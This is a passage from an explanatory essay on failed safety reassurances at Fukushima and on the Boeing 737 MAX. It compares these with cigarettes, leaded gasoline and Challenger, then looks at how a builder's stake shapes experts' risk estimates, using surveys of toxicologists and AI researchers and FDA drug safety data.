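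*Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of the four main Japanese investigations, shows that each sponsor distrusted the others' inquiries and expected them to be biased. The investigations still largely agreed that preparation, safety culture and regulation had been weak, though TEPCO's own inquiry differed on some points. But in October 2012, a reform group inside TEPCO conceded that the company could have taken precautions, and that it had worried that adding them would make the public doubt the existing plants.

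The main defence of TEPCO's decision is that the 2002 forecast was contested. The body that published it had itself rated its confidence in where such earthquakes would occur as low. The civil engineers' method did not include such earthquakes off Fukushima, and Japanese seismologists generally did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake there credible. The forecast also underestimated the earthquake. TEPCO's trial calculation used a magnitude of 8.3, and the earthquake that struck released about 11 times as much energy. But magnitude 9 earthquakes had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar settings on the edge of the Pacific, before the first reactor got its licence.

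### The courts

The courts have had to decide whether this defence is good enough, and they have disagreed.

| Ruling | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Must the state compensate evacuees for failing to make TEPCO act? | No |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Do four former executives owe TEPCO damages? | Yes, about 13.3 trillion yen |
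| Tokyo High Court, January 2023 | Should the criminal acquittals stand? | Yes |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Should the criminal acquittals stand? | Yes, finally |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Do the former executives owe TEPCO damages? | No |

The criminal case concerned the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients, after the evacuation. Public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them. The judges held that the forecast was not reliable enough to require the executives to shut the plant down. One defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, so the Supreme Court's decision covered only Muto and Ichiro Takekuro.

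In the civil case, shareholders sued TEPCO's executives on the company's behalf. The District Court thought a forecast from an official expert body deserved a response, and that waterproofing the important rooms could probably have prevented the disaster. The High Court reversed the ruling in 2025, finding that the executives had no reason to consider the danger urgent enough to require a shutdown. The shareholders could still take the case to the Supreme Court.

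In its June 2022 ruling, the Supreme Court reasoned that even if the government had ordered a seawall, TEPCO would have designed it for a tsunami forecast to come mainly from the south-east. The actual tsunami was larger and came over the whole seafront, so the court concluded that the plant would probably have flooded anyway. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could also have ordered waterproofing.

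These courts decided whether particular people, or the state, had broken a legal duty, and none ruled that the plant had been safe. A builder can meet that legal standard and still give the public a false reassurance. Whether the precautions were worth taking is a separate question. Even if an executive in 2008 had given the forecast only a one in five chance of being right, the risk of such a tsunami from the stretch off Fukushima would have been about 1 in 80 over 30 years. With a loss of 13 trillion yen, the expected cost would be about 160 billion yen, several times the likely price of a wall and far more than the price of watertight doors. If the Supreme Court was right that a wall would have failed, the same reasoning would still justify the doors.

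### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, owned by a different company, Tohoku Electric Power, was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres struck it. Tohoku Electric's early estimate of the highest likely tsunami there was also about 3 metres. But it built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea, partly because Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president, insisted on allowing for much larger tsunamis that had hit that coast centuries before. The company later studied sand that a tsunami had left inland in 869 and raised its estimate to 9.1 metres.

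All three reactors at Onagawa shut down safely, but the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the tsunami's peak. Seawater still entered part of one reactor's building through an underground channel and knocked out some cooling equipment, and only one of the plant's five outside power lines kept working. The same regulator had approved both Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, so its approval did not help anyone judge which site was safer, whereas comparing their ground levels with the largest tsunamis in the region's history would have.

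The operator of Tokai Daini, a plant further south, acted before experts agreed. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The 2011 wave reached about 5.4 metres there. Water entered through an unfinished section of the wall and stopped one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

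### What the regulator and TEPCO say now

Japan replaced NISA with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, require utilities to reassess tsunamis and other natural hazards, guard against losing all safety systems to one cause, and prepare for a melted core. In 2014, when the authority found that the Sendai plant in southern Japan met these rules, its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, told reporters that he would not say the plant was safe, only that it complied. In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

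Politicians have been less careful, and have often called the rules the most stringent in the world. In its review ten years after the disaster, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident warned that such claims could feed a new safety myth. Operators aim to meet the requirements, believe that doing so makes them safe, and offer the public "peace of mind". But the requirements cover only events that somebody anticipated. In a chapter of the same report, *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, Sekiya headed the summary "Re-emergence of the safety myth".

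TEPCO now makes promises about its conduct rather than claims about its plants. In its 2013 reform plan, it pledged to be safer each day than the day before. But in 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its large plant on the Sea of Japan coast, after security failures that included an employee entering the control room with a colleague's identity card. The authority lifted the ban in December 2023, and in January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor there, the first it had run since the accident.

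## What did Boeing say about the safety of the 737 MAX?

Boeing said the 737 MAX flew so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. But the MAX carried new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and Boeing left it out of the pilot manuals. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

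The most detailed account of Boeing's assurances is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft in March 2017, have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were badly flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

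### One sensor

Boeing built the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It put larger engines on a design from the 1960s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, chiefly when the nose was high. If the angle at which a wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To deal with the instability, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle of attack grew too steep.

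The MAX had an angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor on each side of its body, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the system was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing kept the design.

At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move it by 2.5 degrees. They made the change to meet FAA requirements for how the aircraft behaved near a stall. MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers, later told committee staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of possible failures after the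 change, and its table of hazards still gave the old limits.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades below "catastrophic". Aviation authorities allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The lower rating was justified only if pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds.

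Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator test in late 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that the company had told the FAA, and Boeing said the rules did not require it to. One test of one pilot can't show how often airline crews would fail, but Boeing could have tested more crews in the simulator before relying on them.

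### Boeing's staff as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new airliner's design on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification. These employees usually know the aircraft better than any outside official could, but they depend on the manufacturer for their jobs. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

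The House committee documented several cases in which authorised employees working on the MAX did not pass on important information to the FAA. In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised employee agreed to the plan. At least four such employees also knew about the ten-second test.

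In June 2016, after a test flight, another authorised employee worried about what false sensor readings could make MCAS do, but Boeing colleagues discounted the concern. An engineer separately asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabiliser far out of position. This happened on the Lion Air flight two years later. Boeing's staff had noticed the danger, but the FAA did not hear about it. The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

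Boeing also pointed regulators to its KC-46, a military tanker that used a version of MCAS. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing presented the tanker's success as sufficient evidence, although the system on the MAX had important differences. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake when they counted warm-weather flights as evidence about a launch in the cold.

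Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegated certification but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf. It also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees, and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Disputes have continued since the law passed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

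### No simulator required

In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots who already flew the previous 737 "will not require a simulator course", although that decision belonged to its regulator, the FAA. The FAA was still questioning the assumption and did not provisionally agree until August 2016.

Boeing also had a large financial stake in whether the FAA required simulator training. If it did, a 2011 contract obliged Boeing to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The FAA estimated that pilots could complete the approved computer-based course in about two hours.

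In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew only about the weaker version. With MCAS removed, pilots could not learn from the manual that the system existed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the managers' approval.

Some airlines wanted simulator training anyway, and in 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one foreign carrier out of it. When colleagues suggested that simulator training might become compulsory, he wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

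Boeing also misled airlines about a warning light. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that explained how the alert worked but did not mention the fault. The FAA's acting head said safety rules did not require the alert, but it was part of the approved design, so every MAX should have had a working one.

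### The first crash and Boeing's response

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS reacted to a false reading and pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention the switches or the stabiliser's movement.

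A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and about 13 minutes after takeoff the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 6 November, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin telling them to respond to such movements with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it shouldn't. The FAA issued an emergency directive with the same instruction the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which the FAA had included in a draft and then deleted. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, said that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency, and that recognising a runaway stabiliser was more important than diagnosing its cause. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people use automated systems, disagreed. She said that a false reading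 produced different signs from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would slow pilots down.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. On 27 November its officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One official called MCAS "just a little bit of software". When the pilots objected that a single failure could trigger it, he replied that the trained pilot was part of the system. Relying on trained pilots in this way was an accepted design principle, and the crew who landed safely in Jakarta had shown that pilots could stop MCAS. But that crew had needed a third pilot to recognise the problem, and Boeing had withheld information that pilots needed to fulfil this role.

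The officials also told the pilots that Boeing's commitment to safety was "as great as yours", and that a fix might take "maybe six weeks-ish". At the end of January 2019, Boeing still maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were valid. It proposed that pilots learn about the system by reading printed material, the lowest level of training the FAA recognises.

### The FAA's forecast

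In December 2018, the FAA estimated how many more MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted activation, it predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, or one every two years, and more than 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019. The estimate of 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years works out to one crash in about 9,600 aircraft-years, if the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year. At that rate, the fleet of the time would have had a 2 or 3 percent chance of another crash before July. Someone who trusted the estimate could have thought it reasonable to wait a few months, though the risk was high for a modern airliner.

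The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that one pilot in a hundred would fail. If one in ten would fail, the same arithmetic gives 150 crashes over the fleet's life and about a one in five chance of another crash before July. The FAA knew of two unwanted activations in flight, one of which had ended in a crash. That is too few to establish the true rate, and other crews may have stopped MCAS without reporting it, as the Jakarta crew had. But the two cases were a reason not to rely on the 1 percent figure, especially as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

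Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA declined to tell the committee which officials had seen the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he did not know the details. He considered pilots part of the system and the new software the permanent solution. In February 2019, he and other officials told two committee leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

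TEPCO had known about its calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami for nearly three years when the tsunami struck Fukushima. The second 737 MAX crash happened about three months after the FAA's forecast.

### The second crash

Soon after the Ethiopian Airlines flight took off, its left sensor began to give false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew used the switches, as the FAA's directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

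Investigators did not put all the blame on Boeing. Indonesia's final report in 2019 also cited faulty repair of the sensor, the incomplete log entry and the crew's response. Ethiopia's in 2022 blamed MCAS, but American and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to how the crew had flown the aircraft. These disagreements affect how much of each crash to attribute to Boeing, but they do not justify its assurance that existing training was enough, because Boeing had counted on ordinary crews to handle the fault.

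### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case while the defendant meets certain conditions. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers. The department said that senior management had not facilitated the deception. In March 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of related fraud charges.

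| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Boeing signs the three-year agreement |
| 5 January 2024 | A panel blows out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, two days before the agreement's term ends |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department finds that Boeing has breached the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal |
| May 2025 | The department offers Boeing a new deal without a guilty plea |
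| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge at the department's request |
| March 2026 | A federal appeals court upholds the dismissal |
| May 2026 | The court declines to rehear the families' appeals |

The 2025 deal required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. Newsmax reports that this included $444.5 million for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but concluded that he had no power to block it. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued a jury might have acquitted Boeing entirely.

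Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, said that "Boeing deeply regrets" the crashes and has taken "extraordinary steps" to improve its processes (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). He told the appeals court in February that more than 60 victims' families had supported the deal. In May, the court said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court first told the families they had come too early and then that they had come too late.

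Boeing had given the FAA a different account of those processes in December 2018. It acknowledged that it had not analysed false readings from a single sensor in its failure assessment, and had not repeated the assessment after strengthening MCAS. It still concluded that there had been no "process violation or non-compliance". The FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review in early 2019. Boeing may have been right that it followed the rules, but passengers would also have wanted to know whether anyone had tested what happened when the sensor failed.

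### The corrected aircraft

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, almost two years after Boeing suggested that a fix might take six weeks. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It can activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot push so hard that a pilot can't counteract it by pulling on the controls. Pilots must also train in a simulator, which Boeing itself had recommended by January 2020.

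The redesign appears to have solved the MCAS problem. By the time of the second crash, airlines had flown the original MAX for less than two years, with at most 387 aircraft. Its delivery record implies roughly one crash per 130 aircraft-years. At that rate, even a fleet that had not grown would have had more than ten crashes in the five years after the MAX returned to service. News coverage of the criminal case in 2026 still referred to only two fatal crashes.

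Boeing's other assurances about the aircraft have not held up as well. The January 2024 panel blowout on an Alaska Airlines MAX killed nobody and was unrelated to MCAS, but investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Four months after the blowout, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had not improved its compliance as it had promised in the 2021 agreement.

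## When a reassurance fails, were the builders mistaken or dishonest?

In most of the six cases, somebody inside the organisation had a warning, but the people who spoke for the organisation never heard it or found reasons to discount it. These cases are listed in the table as "warning filtered out". A case counts as an honest error if nobody inside is known to have had evidence that would have corrected the claim, and as deliberate deception if the speakers knew the claim was false or misleading.

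| Case | Who spoke | What they claimed | Evidence they cited | What insiders knew | What happened | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | White Star Line | "Designed to be unsinkable" | Watertight compartments | She could float with any two adjoining compartments flooded | Five flooded and she sank | Honest error, overstated in advertising |
| Leaded gasoline | General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation | Safe in ordinary use | Short tests and a demonstration | Workers had died and Midgley had fallen ill | Lead in the blood of millions of children | Warning filtered out, with some deception |
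| Cigarettes | Tobacco companies | "Not injurious to health" | Doctors who doubted the cancer link | Company chemists accepted the link | Mass deaths from smoking | Deliberate deception |
| *Challenger* | NASA managers | One loss in 100,000 flights | Judgment and past successes | Seals had burned on earlier flights | Lost on the 25th flight | Warning filtered out |
| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO and the government | The plant met the official standard | Records of past tsunamis | A trial calculation of 15.7 metres | A wave of 14 to 15 metres | Warning filtered out |
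| 737 MAX | Boeing | No simulator course needed | An assumed four-second pilot response | A test pilot took over ten seconds | Two crashes and 346 deaths | Warning filtered out, with deception of the regulator |

Of these builders, only the cigarette makers have lost a full trial over deceiving the public, and their internal documents support the verdict. Lisa Bero, who studies how sponsors influence research, describes many of these documents in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. In 1954 the companies told the public that their new research committee would find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. A lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1978 that the committee had begun "as a public relations effort". John Hill, the companies' public relations adviser, had persuaded their executives that they would do better to fund science than to avoid it, according to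 *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

The companies also hid their part in research. In 1981 the Japanese scientist Takeshi Hirayama linked lung cancer to breathing other people's smoke. Three tobacco companies then paid for a study in Japan to support their criticism of his work. A law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. The paper acknowledged tobacco funding but not the lawyers' role. One of the original Japanese investigators later reported that the consultant had left out data, and that the full data changed the conclusion. People who are sincerely mistaken about a product have little reason to hide their role in research this way.

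The other judgments are open to dispute. Vaughan thought NASA's managers sincere, while Feynman left open whether they were sincere or wanted to keep the money coming. Japanese courts disagreed over whether TEPCO's executives owed damages. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted one of them. Whether the leaded gasoline case was mostly a filtered warning is a close call. The government's committee also found no clear poisoning among users in 1926, so the makers' confidence was not absurd. But Midgley knew more than he showed reporters when he washed his hands in the additive in front of them, and he had lost a month's work to lead the year before.

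Mistakes and lies can be hard to tell apart, partly because a lie needs one person who knows the truth and denies it. In a large organisation, the person who knows the truth may not be the one who gives the reassurance. The director of the Marshall centre had heard that Thiokol's concern about the cold was settled. The Boeing manager who approved a stronger MCAS said he did not know that it relied on one sensor. An organisation can therefore give a false reassurance even when everyone who speaks for it is sincere.

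Builders can also deliberately avoid learning about harm. In 1986 another Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that its affiliates should "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing the company. An executive who follows such advice may later say truthfully that he has seen no evidence of harm, but it would be odd to call him honestly mistaken.

### How honest people reach optimistic claims

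Some optimism comes from who decides to build. Suppose ten teams assess the same design, whose true chance of disaster is 1 in 100. Each team is competent and unbiased, but its estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of about three. The lowest of the ten estimates will usually be near 1 in 600. If only the most confident team goes ahead, the public will hear from a sincere builder who underestimates the risk by a factor of about six. Career choices can have the same effect, since people who think a product is dangerous are less likely to take jobs making it.

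Once people have committed themselves, they tend to demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail, though nobody had announced a new standard of evidence. Past decisions also make it harder to change course, because a manager who grounds the Shuttle over a burned seal has to explain why he flew it after the previous one burned.

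Bad news also tends to lose force as it moves up an organization. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10. Her supervisor knows that she worries a lot and privately halves the figure before passing it on. If three more managers do the same, the director hears 1 in 160. Each adjustment looks reasonable, and no manager knows that the others have made one too. In practice, managers often drop the number altogether, and the director hears only that "a concern was raised".

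A risk calculation can also include only the failures that somebody has thought of. TEPCO's accident assessments left out flooding, and Boeing's failure analysis left out a false reading from a single sensor. These omissions nearly always make the estimated risk too low, because counting another kind of failure can't lower the estimate.

Experts can be overconfident even when they know exactly which failure they are looking for. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how high an embankment on soft clay could go before the ground gave way. Each engineer gave a best estimate and a range he thought had an even chance of containing the answer. When builders raised the embankment until it failed, the height at failure fell outside all seven ranges. If each range had really had an even chance of containing the answer, and the engineers' errors had been unrelated,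 the chance of this would have been 1 in 128.

The test covered only one embankment, though, and the engineers worked from similar information about the same clay, so their errors were probably related. It is also evidence of overconfidence, which differs from optimism because a range that is too narrow can miss on either the safe or the dangerous side. None of the seven had a financial interest in the embankment. Experts can evidently be overconfident without one, so a builder's misplaced certainty is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

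### Toxicologists and their employers

If having a stake changes how experts read evidence, experts with similar training should disagree according to who employs them. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) compared toxicologists with members of the public. They gave 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology a list of statements, including one that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic and his colleagues later put the same statement to toxicologists in Canada and Britain.

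| Survey | Replies | Industry: share agreeing | Universities: share agreeing | Government: share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to agree, but the gap was much smaller outside the United States. In Britain, about 116 of the replies came from industry and 82 from universities. With groups of that size, a ten-point gap would arise by chance about one time in six.

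The researchers also asked toxicologists whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without mentioning cancer. In Britain, 52 percent of those in industry agreed, compared with 37 percent of those in universities. When the statement was instead about a test finding that a chemical caused cancer, agreement was 22 points lower in industry and slightly higher in universities. In Canada, agreement was lower in both groups, but the drop was about twice as large in industry. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shortened version that Kraus published under the surname Neil with Malmfors and Slovic, calls the American pattern an "affiliation bias".

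People who discount evidence only when it threatens their employer's products would answer like this, but there is also a respectable scientific reason to do so. Cancer tests give animals enormous doses, and 86 percent of all the British toxicologists surveyed agreed that the effects of high doses make such tests overstate the risk to humans. Industry toxicologists also had more experience of testing, so they may have been right. The surveys measured disagreement but couldn't show who was right, because nobody knew the correct answers.

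The groups also differed in other ways. In Britain, women made up 38 percent of the university toxicologists and 23 percent of those in industry, and women generally rated risks higher than men did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) concluded that the effect of the employer could not be separated from the other differences. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) gave the same warning about the Canadian results, where each group had only 37 to 60 people. In both countries, about two-thirds of the toxicologists who received the questionnaire did not return it.

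One British study suggests that loyalty to employers doesn't fully explain why industry scientists see less risk. University toxicologists were much more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, which industry makes. The same was true of suntanning and alcoholic drinks, which few chemical or drug companies have a reason to defend. People who are relaxed about risk in general may be more willing to work in industry.

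### Who paid for the research

The gap can be far larger when a company chooses the author. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking. Reviews summarise existing studies, so all these authors were drawing on much the same evidence. Barnes and Bero tested whether an article's conclusion was related to its quality, topic, year, peer review status, or its author's ties to the tobacco industry. Only the industry ties predicted whether an author would conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

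Bero gives the difference as about 90 times, but that is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the contrast for anyone who reads it as a ratio of percentages. If 75 percent of authors in one set of reviews and 3 percent in another had industry ties, the percentages would differ 25-fold and the odds almost 100-fold. The contrast is enormous on either measure, but it can't show that the money changed anyone's mind. The companies could have looked for scientists who already doubted the harm, and lawyers did help choose which projects to fund. Bero's own work had support from the other side, from the American Cancer Society and a California tobacco research programme. The companies' internal papers are a better reason to believe her account than the statistics alone.

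Drug companies are a less extreme test case. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It found that industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to conclude that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality.

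The sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the usual checks, and they were more likely to have adequate blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Bero points to other stages where a sponsor can influence the outcome, such as choosing the question and deciding whether to publish. A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for large trials of products that have already shown promise.

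The Cochrane review provides solid evidence that sponsors' studies make products look more effective, but almost no evidence about whether they make them look safer. Only four of its papers compared findings about harm, and their combined result was consistent with sponsored studies reporting favourable findings anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

### When the builders know best

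A defender of builders can reply that the makers' views should not be discounted, because makers are the best-informed people available. Nobody outside NASA and Thiokol could have measured how slowly a cold O-ring sprang back. A Boeing employee asked about the single sensor in 2015, and TEPCO's own staff commissioned the calculation of 15.7 metres. Outsiders can also be badly wrong, as Henderson was when he warned that one faulty car could poison people along Fifth Avenue.

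Who gave the warning seems to depend on where the evidence was. The O-rings and MCAS were hidden inside machines, and insiders saw the trouble first. With cigarettes and leaded gasoline, the harm was spread through the population, and doctors and government scientists raised the alarm. Company chemists later confirmed the danger of cigarettes privately. At Fukushima, a government body made the forecast, and TEPCO's staff used it to calculate a wave height for the site. Insiders' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to trust them about parts and tests, but a much weaker reason to trust them about slow harm to customers, which a company may have no way to detect and little wish to look for.

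Having a stake affects experts' judgment too. Rocketdyne's engineers, who built the Shuttle's main engines and knew them best, were far more confident in them than NASA's engineers were.

Warnings from insiders also look clearer after a disaster than before it. If engineers on a large programme filed 300 serious warnings and three were right, investigators after an accident would find the warning that came true and ask how anybody could have ignored it. The managers would have seen it among 299 others, each from a worried engineer. NASA's managers had several hundred critical parts to worry about, and TEPCO's warning rested on a disputed forecast.

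This is a good defence against the charge of lying, but it does not excuse managers who treated an unproven warning as if it had been refuted. They could easily have checked it, for example by plotting the temperatures of all the earlier flights or putting more crews in the simulator.

### AI researchers in companies and universities

The largest survey to compare AI researchers in industry and universities found hardly any difference in how much danger they see in AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked people who had published AI research how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The median answer was 5 percent in both groups. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the overall effect of machines that can outperform people at every task. They gave a median chance of about 13 percent to an "extremely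 good" result, compared with 10 percent in universities, and they gave a median of 30 percent to a good result on balance, compared with 25. Both groups gave a median of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" result.

This is weaker evidence than the toxicology surveys. The industry group combines staff at frontier AI developers with researchers at other companies. University researchers who publish on AI also help build it and gain from its success, so they are a poor stand-in for outsiders. Medians can also hide a difference among the most worried people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, the mean answer to one version of the extinction question was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent. A minority must therefore have given much higher figures, and that minority could be larger in one group than the other.

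Grace and colleagues found that the median answer was 9 percent among people who had thought about the question a lot and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

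## How often do reassurances fail when the successes are counted too?

The six failures described so far would be 60 percent of ten safety reassurances but 0.6 percent of a thousand. Builders must have given far more than a thousand, since they vouch for nearly everything from kettles to bridges, but nobody keeps a record of these claims and their outcomes. Even with such a record, a single failure rate covering both kettles and reactors would not be much use.

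Estimating a failure rate makes more sense in fields where somebody recorded the claim beforehand and the outcome afterwards. Medicines, nuclear reactors, rockets and airliners come closest, though their records have gaps. After Fukushima, when Rose and Sweeting estimated the rate of reactor meltdowns, they had to rely on one list from a newspaper and another from an academic, because the IAEA had no public list of nuclear accidents.

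### Medicines

A company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it in the United States. The label lists the side effects known at approval, and the FDA's later actions show much of what the company and the agency had missed.

The FDA approved 222 new drugs and biological medicines from 2001 to 2010. Researchers followed them until 2017, for a median of nearly 12 years. Three left the market because of safety concerns. The FDA also added 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and issued 59 safety communications, which alert doctors and patients to a new concern. These withdrawals, warnings and communications affected 71 of the 222 products.

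The failure rate is therefore 1.4 percent if only withdrawals count as failures and 32 percent if all of these actions do. Neither is the true figure, because the two rates apply to different claims.

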